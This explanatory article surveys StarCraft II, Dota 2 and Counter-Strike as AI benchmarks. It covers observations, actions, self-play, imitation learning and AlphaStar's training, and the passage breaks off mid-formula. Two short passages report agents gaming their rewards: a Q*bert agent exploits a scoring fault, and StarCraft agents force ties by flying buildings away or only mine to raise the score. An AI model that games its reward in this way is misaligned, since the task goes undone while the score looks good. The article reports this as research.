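# StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Counter-Strike as AI benchmarks

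## The three games and the terms a game benchmark uses

StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Counter-Strike are commercial multiplayer video games that AI researchers also use as benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other, with people and over time. In one of the simplest, from the StarCraft II research tools, the AI moves a single soldier around a small map and scores a point each time the soldier reaches a beacon. A much harder benchmark is to win a full match against a specified opponent.

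Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft II in 2010. Valve released Dota 2 in 2013 and also publishes Counter-Strike. Two versions of Counter-Strike appear in research, Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (2012) and its successor, Counter-Strike 2 (2023). All three games have professional competitions and a large amateur following. Their makers designed them to entertain, so readers need to know roughly how a match works to understand the research results.

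### One match of each game

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy (RTS) game, in which players build an economy and command an army without taking turns. Competitive matches are usually one against one, and each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings. Workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings that produce fighting units, and research that unlocks better ones. Growth and defence draw on the same resources, so a player who neglects defence can lose to an early attack, while one who spends too much on it can fall behind. The "fog of war" hides whatever is out of sight of a player's own units, so players must send scouts to see what the opponent is building. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) note in *StarCraft II* that a game can last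 from a few minutes to an hour, and that an early choice of what to build may have no visible consequence until the armies meet.

Dota 2 is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and each player controls one character, called a hero, chosen before the match from a pool of more than a hundred. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, with defensive towers along them. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps constantly stream down the lanes and attack any enemy they meet. A hero earns gold to buy items by landing the killing blow on a creep, and gains new abilities with experience. Much of the early game is therefore a race to grow stronger, and much of the later game is team fights over towers and territory. A hero who dies returns to the base after a wait. The match ends when one team destroys the other's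 "ancient", a large structure inside the base, after about 45 minutes (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Counter-Strike is a first-person shooter (FPS), in which the player sees the world through the eyes of an armed character. In the standard match, five Terrorists face five Counter-Terrorists over many short rounds. The Terrorists try to plant a bomb at one of two sites and guard it until it explodes. The Counter-Terrorists win the round if they defuse the bomb, kill the Terrorists before they plant it, or keep them from planting it until time runs out. A player who dies sits out the rest of the round. Players buy weapons at the start of each round, so a team must also decide when to spend its money and when to save it. The first team to win thirteen rounds wins the match.

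Some research uses deathmatch, a simpler mode with no bomb, in which dead players return to the map at random places. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (Pearce and Zhu, 2021) groups the game's skills by how far ahead a player has to think. Aim and movement matter from moment to moment, navigation and ammunition over somewhat longer periods, and money, strategy and teamwork over the longest. Deathmatch tests the first two groups but not the third, so an agent reported to be "playing Counter-Strike" may not have been tested on money, strategy or teamwork.

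### Agents, observations and actions

An agent is the AI system that observes the game and chooses actions. An observation is the information the agent receives at one moment, and it doesn't have to look like the screen. In the StarCraft II tools of Vinyals and colleagues, it is mainly a stack of grids laid over the map. One grid records the type of unit at each point, another that unit's remaining health, and another whether the point is visible. Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent receives a cropped image of the screen, shrunk to 280 by 150 pixels.

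An action is one command to the game, and researchers decide how much it includes. To move a StarCraft II unit, a person presses a key, perhaps holds down another to queue the order, and clicks on a destination. The 2017 tools combine these steps into one action with two arguments, whether to queue and where to go. Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent chooses an action sixteen times a second. Each action combines keys and clicks with a mouse movement, which the agent picks from 19 horizontal and 13 vertical steps. Action counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

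The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Berner and colleagues define it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. The probability of action a at time t is written π(a | o₁, …, oₜ), where o₁, …, oₜ are the observations up to then. The agent's action must then be chosen from this distribution. Pearce and Zhu had their agent take the most probable mouse movement, because random draws made it move jerkily. They did draw at random for firing, jumping and reloading, because the probability of these actions seldom exceeds one half and an agent that always took the more likely option would hardly ever reload.

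The policy needs the history because of partial observability, which means that a player sees only part of the game state. In Dota 2, fog hides heroes who walk into it, and a good player keeps estimating where they are. In Counter-Strike, walls block a player's view, and players can't see behind themselves. StarCraft II has both fog and a camera that shows one portion of the map in detail, so a human player has to keep choosing where to look.

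A game interface, or API, is software that gives an agent the game state as data and accepts its commands. Blizzard provides one for StarCraft II that lets a program start a game, read observations, issue actions and review recordings. Pearce and Zhu had no such interface for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, so their agent plays from the screen image alone and acts through mouse and keyboard inputs.

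The easiest opponent to find is the built-in bot, a computer player that ships with the game. StarCraft II's bot has ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheat by receiving extra resources or seeing more of the map than a player should. The bot follows handwritten rules, which make it fast and consistent. This is useful in a benchmark, but Vinyals and colleagues describe the bot's strategies as narrow and easy to exploit. An agent can learn to beat such a bot by finding one thing the bot handles badly. Counter-Strike's bots also have several difficulty levels, and Pearce and Zhu report that their agent roughly matched the medium bot, which they liken to a casual human player.

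### How an agent learns to play

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. It doesn't need a set of correct answers. Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that the agent acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the agent learns from many such exchanges which actions are rewarded.

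The most obvious reward for StarCraft II is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. It arrives only at the end of the game, after thousands of actions, and doesn't show which of them led to the result. The 2017 tools therefore offer a second reward, the change in a running score that adds up the player's resources, research, units and buildings. Mining raises this score and losing units lowers it. Training a soldier leaves it unchanged, since the soldier is worth as much as the resources spent on it. This reward gives the agent feedback throughout the game, but the agent can collect it by mining without ever attacking anyone. Vinyals and colleagues say that they care most about the result of the match, and that the running score correlates with winning only to some extent.

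In a two-sided game, the learner also needs an opponent. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opposition improves as it does. OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Older opponents help because an agent that trains only against its current self can cycle endlessly among strategies A, B and C if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar, describes this problem and notes that training against a mixture of all past versions avoids it.

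Behavioural cloning does without reward altogether. It trains a policy to predict what a human player did in the same situation. The training data are pairs of an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the human took. Training then looks for the network parameters θ that make the total error

Σᵢ ℓ(aᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

as small as possible, where ℓ measures how far the prediction lies from the human's action. If a Counter-Strike player saw an enemy to the right of the crosshair and flicked the mouse to the right, the network learns to give that flick a high probability when it gets a similar picture. This is efficient, because the agent never has to discover by accident that aiming at enemies is a good idea.

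Pearce and Zhu name two drawbacks of training an agent to imitate people. The agent can be only as good as the people it copies, and in practice may be worse. Small errors also add up. One slightly wrong turn takes the agent to a spot where no human in the recordings stood, so its next prediction is worse and it drifts further off course. Imitation combines well with reinforcement learning, and AlphaStar's developers first trained it to imitate recorded human games and then improved it by reinforcement learning.

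### From board games to video games

Most of these ideas are older than the three games. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, through self-play until it played backgammon nearly as well as the best people. IBM's Deep Blue used a different method to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with rules of thumb. Go took longer because, as Plaat recounts, nobody found a rule of thumb that judged a Go position well and quickly enough. In 2013 a neural network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, combined this kind of learning with search and beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Researchers then turned to StarCraft II and Dota 2, where AlphaStar and OpenAI Five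 reached the top ranks of human play in 2019.

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position. Backgammon adds chance but no hidden information. Poker hides cards, but its players take turns. In the video games, both sides act at the same time, each on what it can see. Plaat counts simultaneous action as a form of hidden information because neither player knows what the other is doing at that moment. The games also run in real time. StarCraft II updates 22.4 times a second at the "fast" setting, which seems continuous to a player, and while one player is deciding, the other can keep mining, building and attacking.

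Dota 2 and Counter-Strike are played by teams of five who have to act together, while chess, Go and backgammon have no teammates. StarCraft II in its usual form has none either, although each player has to make hundreds of units cooperate. The one-against-one StarCraft match that researchers mostly use is zero-sum, because one player wins and the other loses. Plaat's table of games lists StarCraft as "non-zero-sum", meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss, which is wrong for this kind of match.

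### A test, a training ground and a source of data

Saying that a paper "uses StarCraft II" or "uses Counter-Strike" can mean one of three things. The game can be a test of how well a finished system plays, a training ground where a system plays to improve, or a source of data, where researchers use recordings of people playing. The StarCraft II release of 2017 supported all three uses. It included bots and small tasks for scoring an agent, an environment for training it, and a collection of human replays, which are recordings from which a match can be reconstructed.

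The most damaging mistake is to confuse a test with a training ground. If an agent practises against the built-in bot and is then scored against the same bot, a good score shows that it can beat that bot, and possibly little else. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses one game for both purposes but keeps them separate. The researchers built a small strategy game that runs entirely in text, arguing that StarCraft II was made for human eyes and hands and suits language models (systems that read and write text) badly. For the test, 18 models played a tournament of 900 games. For training, two of the weaker models practised against four scripted bots on one map, while a stronger model read their games and wrote them a short handbook of advice.

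Artiles and colleagues then tested the learners against opponents that the learners had never practised against. Claude Haiku 4.5 had come last in the tournament and lost all ten of its games there against Claude Sonnet 5. After twelve rounds of practice, it won 55% of its games against Sonnet but none against the stronger Claude Opus 5. Testing Haiku only against the practice bots would have shown neither the improvement nor its limit.

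A game can supply data without an AI player. *Switch-JustDance* (2025) cites the example of Grand Theft Auto V, which researchers used to generate labelled street scenes for training driving vision systems. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) likewise lists recordings used to train game-playing agents separately from games used as public benchmarks.

Counter-Strike is an especially rich source of data because its match recordings, known as demos, store each player's position, direction of view, key presses and weapon from moment to moment. The game can also replay a demo from any player's viewpoint. *EgoCS-400K* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used public demos of more than 1,000 professional matches to render every round from all ten viewpoints, producing over 400,000 videos and 10,000 hours of play. The videos are intended for training world models, which predict what will be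 seen next from what has been seen and the action taken. A world model that does well on such data has learned how the view changes when a player turns or throws a grenade, but this doesn't show whether it could win a round.

Recordings are also reused, and later descriptions can omit details of how they were made. Pearce and Zhu collected 95 hours of human deathmatch play to train an agent to imitate it, and the DIAMOND world model was later trained on the same recordings. A table in *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) lists those 95 hours as having exact actions. However, Pearce and Zhu recorded the games as spectators, without access to the players' keys, and inferred the actions afterwards by rule. For example, if the ammunition count dropped between two frames, they inferred that the player had fired. Firing is easy to infer this way but, as Pearce and Zhu note, movement keys are much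 harder, because a player may also slow down due to a heavier weapon or a collision.

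## How a game is chosen: its demands, its players and its access

A researcher who picks a commercial game as a benchmark gives up control over its rules, graphics and release schedule, so the game has to offer advantages in return. Vinyals and colleagues listed six when they released the StarCraft II tools in 2017. Games have a clear measure of success and produce a rich stream of observations. Their makers set the difficulty for human players, so researchers can't adjust the task to suit their own algorithm. They run the same way everywhere, so tasks are easy to share. Some have keen human players to compare with. And because games are simulations, researchers can control them precisely and run many at once. Julian Togelius, an AI professor at New York University, put the point about scoring more bluntly in Quartz's *Why are AI researchers so obsessed with games?*, saying that "the real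 world doesn't have interesting tasks," while a game has a score and a winner.

Few games have all six advantages. Before settling on one, a researcher can ask:

- Does the match format require the ability under study, whether control, navigation, teamwork or strategy?
- How long is a match, and how many decisions does the agent make in it?
- Are there enough human players, at enough levels of skill, to show what a score means?
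- Are there recordings to learn from?
- Does the publisher provide an interface, and do its terms allow research?
- How many frames of play can the project afford?
- Would a simpler game, built for research, answer the same question?

### Control, navigation, teamwork and strategy

Control means carrying out an intended move accurately and in time. Counter-Strike tests it hardest, provided the agent plays from the screen. Targets are small and moving, and shots are less accurate while the player walks, so the agent has to coordinate aiming with movement. Pearce and Zhu gave their agent mouse steps of 2, 4 and 10 units for fine aiming and 200 and 300 for large turns, because precision matters much more when lining up a shot than when turning a corner. Most of the difficulty disappears if a program can read the enemies' positions from the game's data, because perfect aim is then simple geometry,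 as Pearce and Zhu point out.

StarCraft II tests how many commands a player can issue, because a large army needs constant attention. People issue between 30 and 300 commands a minute, and professionals often exceed 500 in bursts. A Dota 2 player usually controls only one hero, and Berner and colleagues regard reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in that game.

Navigation is also hardest in Counter-Strike. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, the player looks down on the map and clicks on a destination, and the game works out the route. A Counter-Strike player sees only what lies ahead and has to steer around every corner. Pearce and Zhu first gave their agent only the last few frames as a record of the past, and it often got stuck in doors and corners. Adding a network layer with a longer memory largely solved the problem.

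Of the three games, Dota 2 is the hardest test of teamwork. Its heroes have different abilities, which a team has to combine when it picks its heroes and again in every fight. The five players also have to decide, over most of an hour, which of them should get the gold. Counter-Strike teams have five players too, but they all move and fight in much the same way, and a round ends within a few minutes.

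A change of format can remove the need for teamwork. *The Dota 2 Bot Competition* (Font and Mahlmann, 2021) describes a contest in which one hero fights one other in the middle lane, and the player whose first tower falls loses. The organisers hoped to test cooperation eventually, but their software could connect only one outside program to a match. Teamwork in five-against-five matches can also be easier for a machine than for people. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network on nearly identical observations, so none had to predict how an unfamiliar teammate would behave.

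StarCraft II is the hardest of the three games strategically. One player makes every decision about economy, research and army, while the opponent's preparations are mostly hidden. No plan beats all others, which is why DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the game to rock-paper-scissors. Good plans are also hard to discover by practice. *AlphaStar* gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them badly at first and does worse, so trial and error leads it back to ground units. Counter-Strike is more forgiving because each round starts afresh, and a bad plan loses one round and some money.

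### The three games beside chess and Go

The table compares the video games with chess and Go, the two board games that AI researchers had studied most before them. The figures for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from Berner and colleagues, and those for StarCraft II come from the 2017 tools and AlphaStar. The Counter-Strike figures for decisions, observations and actions describe Pearce and Zhu's agent.

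| Game | Match length | Decisions per match | Observation size | Available actions | Hidden information | Players per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 80 moves | About 40 per player | About 1,000 values | About 35 | None | 1 |
| Go | About 150 moves | About 75 per player | About 6,000 values | About 250 | None | 1 |
| StarCraft II | About 10 minutes, up to an hour | About 1,700 in 10 minutes, at one every 8 frames | A stack of grids, each with 4,096 values at 64 × 64 | About 10⁸ or 10²⁶, depending on the interface | Fog of war, limited camera view | 1 |
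| Dota 2 | About 45 minutes | About 20,000 per hero | About 16,000 values | 8,000 to 80,000 | Fog of war | 5 |
| Counter-Strike | 13 to 24 rounds before overtime | 960 per minute of play | 126,000 values | 247 mouse movements, combined with keys and clicks | Whatever is behind walls or behind the player | 5 |

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a 45-minute match has 81,000 frames. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so each of its heroes made about 20,000 decisions per match. A chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, counting both players' moves. Each hero therefore made roughly 500 times as many decisions as one chess player and 270 times as many as one Go player.

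These ratios exaggerate the difference in difficulty. A chess move is a complete step in a plan, while a Dota 2 decision covers 0.13 seconds, so a twenty-second walk takes 150 of them. The count also depends on how often the researchers have the agent act. If OpenAI Five had acted on every frame, it would have made 81,000 decisions in the same match. Long matches are still an obstacle to learning when the reward comes only at the end.

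The number of available actions depends even more on the interface, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a harder game. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues counted about 10⁸ possible actions in StarCraft II for an agent that used point-and-click commands, as a person does. For AlphaStar they counted about 10²⁶, because each action also specified which of the agent's units should obey and when the agent would next act.

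Observation sizes are also hard to compare directly. Counter-Strike's 126,000 values are the colours in a shrunken screen image (280 × 150 pixels, with three colour values each), and many of them show walls and floor. Dota 2's 16,000 values include facts such as a unit's health and position, which a Counter-Strike agent has to work out from the image. Researchers can use the table to see what kind of difficulty each game contains, but they can't rank the games by multiplying the numbers together.

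### What a large player base supplies

If a game has enough human players, researchers can measure an AI's skill by ranking it among them. Blizzard's online service, Battle.net, rates StarCraft II players and sorts them into seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster. In 2019, about 90,000 people on its European server had played enough in the preceding months to hold a rank. A version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human games placed above 84% of ranked players, and the final version placed above 99.8%. Games against the built-in "Elite" bot would have been much less useful for comparing the two versions, because the imitating version already won 96% of them when both sides played Protoss.

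Professional players let developers test an agent against the strongest human opponents. In August 2018 OpenAI Five won one of three games against the professional Team Secret, then lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. Between October 2018 and April 2019 it won all twelve games against four professional teams, the last two against the reigning champions, OG. Professionals can also judge whether a contest is reasonable. AlphaStar's developers consulted professionals and Blizzard staff about the limits on the agent's speed and view.

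Ordinary players are useful for finding a bot's weaknesses. In 2017, before OpenAI Five, OpenAI showed a one-on-one bot that beat leading professionals. Cowling recounts in *Millions of dollars are being spent to create superhuman video gamers* that the organisers then offered prizes to the first 50 people in the crowd who could beat it. Players won all 50 prizes with odd strategies that the bot had never encountered. A researcher with a handful of hired testers would probably have missed some of these strategies.

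Players also provide researchers with free recordings. AlphaStar learned to imitate people from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%. In shooters, researchers had mostly recorded their own play. Pearce and Zhu found that this usually produced one to five hours of data, partly because playing repetitive modes at low resolution is tedious. Their own 95 hours came from strangers playing Counter-Strike for fun.

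A game with a serious competitive scene also has carefully tested rules. If one StarCraft race or Dota 2 hero were far stronger than the rest, players would soon notice, and the publisher would have a reason to correct it. An agent is therefore less likely to win through one overpowered choice instead of good play.

The same corrections make results harder to compare over time. Valve released Dota 2 version 7.21d shortly before the match against OG, and OpenAI moved its agent to that version eight days before playing. Blizzard changed the set of competition maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test, so the agent played only on the four maps from its training that were still in use. The 2026 International used Dota 2 version 7.41e. Scores from 2019 and 2026 therefore come from different versions of the game, unless researchers keep an old version and run both agents on it.

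Dota 2 and Counter-Strike, both Valve games, still have very large audiences. According to OpenAI, Dota 2 averaged between 500,000 and 1,000,000 concurrent players from 2013 to 2019. *Dota 2 Player Count In 2026* (2026) gives an average of 617,472 for February 2026, up from between 420,000 and 440,000 in 2023. Daily peaks are higher. GaugeDB's *Dota 2 Steam Charts & Player Count* recorded 1,097,854 concurrent players on 25 October 2026, and its *Counter-Strike 2 Steam Charts & Player Count* recorded a 24-hour peak of 1,259,590 on 21 November. Lilly (2026) reported in *Steam Tops 43 Million Concurrent Players To Smash Another Record* that Counter-Strike 2 was still the most-played game on Steam, Valve's online store, in October.

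Prize money, by contrast, has fallen. The International's prize pool exceeded $35 million in 2019 and reached $40 million in 2021, according to rdy.gg's *The International 2026 prize pool breaches $3,000,000* (2026). In 2026 it was $3,357,085, less than a tenth of the 2019 sum. Players' *The International 2026 Tournament Has Concluded in Shanghai* (2026) attributes this to the end of the Battle Pass, a paid package of in-game extras whose sales used to fund most of the pool. The number of people playing did not collapse with the prize pool. Rankings and professional teams are better guides to the strength of the human opposition than prize money, which mainly reflects how the publisher sells the game.

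### Access and running cost

A game that meets the earlier criteria can still be impractical if researchers lack good access to it. StarCraft II is the most accessible of the three because Blizzard provides the research interface and a Linux version that runs without a display. Blizzard's matchmaking system also paired AlphaStar with human players who had agreed to take part in the experiment.

Valve provides a scripting interface for writing Dota 2 bots, but connecting an outside program is more awkward. Scripts can access only what their own side can see, which prevents accidental cheating through the fog of war. To connect an outside program, Font and Mahlmann had to build a modified version of the game that sends its state to the program as text about every 33 milliseconds and waits for a command. They had no way to speed up play, so at 30 to 60 minutes a match, one copy of the game running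 around the clock gets through 24 to 48 matches a day.

OpenAI began with the same scripting interface and found it somewhat slow at collecting the game state. Valve then helped OpenAI add a faster method. A small university group planning a Dota 2 project may not get that help, so it may not be able to work at OpenAI's scale.

Counter-Strike: Global Offensive offered no research interface, so Pearce and Zhu worked from the screen and recorded games on Valve's public servers. A researcher planning to do the same needs permission as well as technical access, so it is worth checking the current licence and server rules first. A program that takes information from a shooter and moves the mouse works much as a cheating tool does, and a publisher may treat it as one.

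Speed matters too, but the total amount of play matters more than running a single match faster than real time. OpenAI ran its training games at about half normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many. For every AlphaStar agent in training, DeepMind ran 16,000 StarCraft II matches at once on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each, or nearly four matches per core. In an earlier fourteen-day training run, which DeepMind described in January 2019, each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft II.

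Training on billions of frames is practical only if each frame takes little computation. Pearce and Zhu report that Counter-Strike runs at about 200 frames a second on a modern graphics processor, while the much older shooter Doom runs at 7,000 on a single ordinary processor. That makes Doom 35 times faster on cheaper hardware, but the comparison is rough, since their own summaries of the gap range from "an order of magnitude" to a factor of 100. At the reported rates, a billion frames would take about 40 hours in Doom and 58 days in Counter-Strike. OpenAI Five's training system processed a billion frames in about 17 minutes.

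The computing needed to produce each frame can decide which learning method a project uses. Pearce and Zhu had one machine running the game, which ruled out many forms of reinforcement learning, so they trained their agent to imitate human players. OpenAI gave its agent data instead of images, partly because it wanted to study planning more than vision, and partly because rendering every frame would have multiplied its computing bill many times over. A researcher who wants to test vision in a modern game should budget for rendering before choosing the game.

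### The case for building a game

Some researchers avoid these problems by writing their own games, such as microRTS, a small strategy game with its own research competition. Font and Mahlmann say it appeals to researchers because engineering problems can take priority over the research in a commercial RTS game. A purpose-built game can run quickly on ordinary computers, and its rules won't change unexpectedly just before an experiment. Its makers can also design its input to suit the systems being tested, as Artiles and colleagues did with their text game.

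Its makers can also vary it freely. Togelius randomises the levels his agents play, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising one level or exploiting one flaw. The fixed levels of a commercial game make such exploits more likely. *Quartz* reports that researchers at the University of Freiburg trained an agent on the Atari game Q*bert, and it found that jumping between platforms in a certain way triggered a fault worth hundreds of thousands of points. The agent collected the points and largely stopped playing the game as people do.

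The main objection to building a game for research is that a researcher who designs both the game and the agent can make the game too easy without meaning to. A simplified strategy game might leave out the feature that the agent handles badly. A new game also has few experienced players, so a win rate of 80% is hard to interpret, and the agent has no record of human matches to learn from.

A small game that takes little compute is usually the right tool for finding out whether one learning algorithm beats another, because researchers can repeat the experiment many times and change one thing at a time. A researcher who wants to claim that an agent plays as well as skilled people needs a game that skilled people play. Projects can also combine the two, as the StarCraft II release does by including small tasks built with the game's own map editor. Vinyals and colleagues encouraged others to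 make more. Each task keeps the real game's units and controls but isolates a single skill, and any laboratory with the map file can run an identical test.

### Are famous games chosen for publicity?

Cowling argues that large companies invest in esports games because they give "an easy performance measure that generates substantial public interest". He traces this back to IBM's chess match with Garry Kasparov. Publicity can also distort the choice of format, because a company that wants a headline has reason to pick one its agent can win. The early Dota 2 victories came in a one-against-one version that allowed only one hero. Cowling compares this to beating a professional basketball player one on one, which is impressive but leaves out the team.

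Dota 2 is both famous and useful as a benchmark because so many people have tried hard to become good at it. Their effort is why people care about a win and why the win is informative. An unknown game would bring less publicity, and its best players would be weaker opponents. The work can also have uses beyond the match, since OpenAI trained a robot hand with the same code as its Dota 2 agent.

The reply justifies choosing a famous game, but not relying on a single show match. Berner and colleagues accepted that beating OG, the world champions, once did not prove that their agent could handle everything human players might try. Five days after the match, they opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days. Of the 3,193 teams that played it, 29 beat it, winning 42 of the 7,257 games between them.

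## What StarCraft II tests: planning an economy and commanding an army

A StarCraft II player runs an economy and commands an army at the same time. Players call managing the economy "macro", which includes deciding how many workers to train, when to open a second base and what to research. They call controlling units in the field "micro". The two compete for attention, since a player who spends ten seconds steering a fight can't use that time to order new workers. Researchers have used full matches to test both together and smaller tasks to test one alone.

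### What the agent sees and commands

The tools that Vinyals and colleagues released in 2017 give an agent two stacks of map grids. The "minimap" covers the whole map coarsely, and the "screen" shows the area under the camera in detail. The agent can give most commands only within the screen, so it must move the camera as a person does. It also receives numbers, such as its stock of minerals. When the researchers tried playing from the grids, they found that a person could still pick out and control a Zergling, one of the smallest units, at a resolution of 64 by 64.

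An action consists of a function, such as "attack", and its arguments. There are about 300 functions and 13 types of argument. Drawing a box to select some soldiers takes three arguments: whether to add them to the current selection, and the two corners of the box. A list of every possible combination would run to millions of entries, so a policy can choose the parts in order. If a⁰ is the function and a¹, …, aᴸ are its arguments, the probability of the whole action in situation s is

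π(a | s) = π(a⁰ | s) × π(a¹ | a⁰, s) × … × π(aᴸ | a⁰, …, aᴸ⁻¹, s).

For example, the agent chooses to build a barracks and then picks a location that suits one. The first reinforcement learning agents used a cruder method that chose all the parts of an action independently. AlphaStar later chose each part based on the ones before it.

The release also contains a "raw" interface. It lists every visible unit with its position and health, has no camera, and lets a program command any unit without selecting it first. Vinyals and colleagues regarded this as cheating in a comparison with people. With either interface, the game waits for the agent's decision, so a slow agent is not at a disadvantage. A comparison of two StarCraft II results needs to account for which interface each agent used and whether the game ran in real time.

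### Seven small tasks and one large failure

The release included seven mini-games, each with its own small map, time limit and score. The table compares the mean score of the best 2017 learning agent on each mini-game with the scores of one novice (a game tester at DeepMind) and one player from the Grandmaster league.

| Mini-game | Task | Best agent | Novice | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
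| MoveToBeacon | Walk to a marked spot | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| CollectMineralShards | Gather scattered minerals with two soldiers | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | Search a map and kill what is there | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| DefeatRoaches | Fight with nine soldiers against four stronger units | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | Fight a mixed enemy group | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | Expand a small economy | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
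| BuildMarines | Build up a base and train soldiers | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents did worst on BuildMarines, which needs the longest chain of correct steps: building workers, then supply buildings, then barracks, then soldiers. The best learning agent averaged 6 soldiers, fewer than the 8 produced by the best of many randomly generated networks. The human scores are rough guides, because each comes from one person, and the novice slightly outscored the Grandmaster on two tasks.

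A year later, the agent in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) beat the Grandmaster's score on four of the seven mini-games. Its network had an added component for working out relations between things on the map. The mini-games were therefore almost too easy to serve as a test of expert skill, although agents still could not master the full game. Vinyals and colleagues had presented them as unit tests, checks that an agent should pass before anyone expects it to win a match.

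In 2017, the researchers trained agents with three network designs on the full game, for 600 million decisions per run against the easiest built-in bot, and none learned to win a single game. The most successful agent trained on wins and losses forced ties by flying its Terran buildings out of the bot's reach until the 30-minute limit. Agents trained on the running score mostly left their first workers mining and built nothing.

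Imitation looked more promising. The team trained a network on 800,000 recorded games to predict the player's next action. In an unrestricted match, the network was better at producing soldiers than any of the reinforcement learners were in BuildMarines, where players can do little else.

### AlphaStar's first two stages

During both imitation and reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's network takes in a list of visible units and an overview map. It outputs what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next observation. Another input, called z, summarises a strategy from a human game by listing the first 20 units and buildings in order, along with everything the player built or researched over the match. During imitation, the developers set z to zero 10% of the time so that the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy.

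The network's design mattered a great deal during imitation training. In tests by Vinyals and colleagues for the 2019 paper, a simple baseline network trained this way never beat the built-in Elite bot. Letting the network choose how long to wait raised its win rate to 7%. Adding a component that picks units from a list raised it to 36%, adding one that relates units to each other raised it to 71%, and adding one that places each unit's data at its position on the map raised it to 87%. The developers then trained the agent further on 16,000 games won by very strong players.

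In the second stage, the agent learned from the results of its own matches. This training alone would have led it away from the human strategies it had learned, so the developers penalised it whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation agent. In some matches, they also gave it a strategy z from a human game and a small extra reward for following it.

Smaller experiments show how much the human data contributed. They used one race and one map, and rated agents on the Elo scale, where a larger gap between two ratings means a more one-sided match. A bot that never acts was rated 0, and the easiest built-in bot was rated 418.

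| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies z as well | 1,540 |

Without human games to learn from, the agent was still worse than the easiest bot after ten billion steps, much as in 2017. Practising freely after learning to imitate people added only 84 points over imitation alone. Most of the later gain came from making the agent keep exploring what people do. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence that practice can refine strategies people have already found, but weak evidence that a program can discover StarCraft strategy for itself.

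Another experiment tested the value function, a second output that estimates who is winning. This estimate helps evaluate the agent's actions long before the match ends. During training, AlphaStar's value function received the opponent's observations, but the policy never did. The agent won 82% of its test games when trained this way, compared with 22% when the value function lacked those observations.

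### Why playing against oneself goes in circles

The third stage dealt with the choice of opponents, because self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind illustrates this with three Protoss units. Immortals can't shoot flying units such as Void Rays. Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays but lose to Immortals. Suppose a player commits to one unit and has the following chances of winning, which are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

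| Win rate of the row against the column | Void Rays | Stalkers | Immortals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void Rays | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Stalkers | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Immortals | 20% | 80% | 50% |

An agent that practises only against itself can keep beating its previous version without improving overall. If it starts by building Immortals, it will switch to Void Rays, which beat Immortals in 80% of games. It will then switch to Stalkers, which beat Void Rays equally often, and then back to Immortals, which beat Stalkers equally often. Against an opponent who picks one of the three units at random, every version wins (50 + 20 + 80) / 3 = 50% of its games.

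In fictitious self-play, the agent practises against all its past versions in equal proportion. If half of those versions built Void Rays, a quarter built Stalkers and a quarter built Immortals, then Stalkers win 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 20 = 57.5% of games, Void Rays win 50% and Immortals 42.5%. The agent therefore builds more Stalkers, which makes Void Rays a smaller part of its history. The process settles when each unit has a one-third share. Every choice then wins half the time, so no player can do better by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. A player who mixes the three units equally can't be exploited, but a player who always builds the same unit can.

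Real matches are less rigid, since a player can scout and change plans halfway through. They also contain far more than three strategies, and DeepMind found that fictitious self-play alone didn't produce strong agents. It wastes many games on old versions that the agent already beats every time. AlphaStar instead met difficult opponents more often. If p(B) is the agent's chance of beating opponent B, it met B with probability

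(1 − p(B))ᵏ / Σ_C (1 − p(C))ᵏ,

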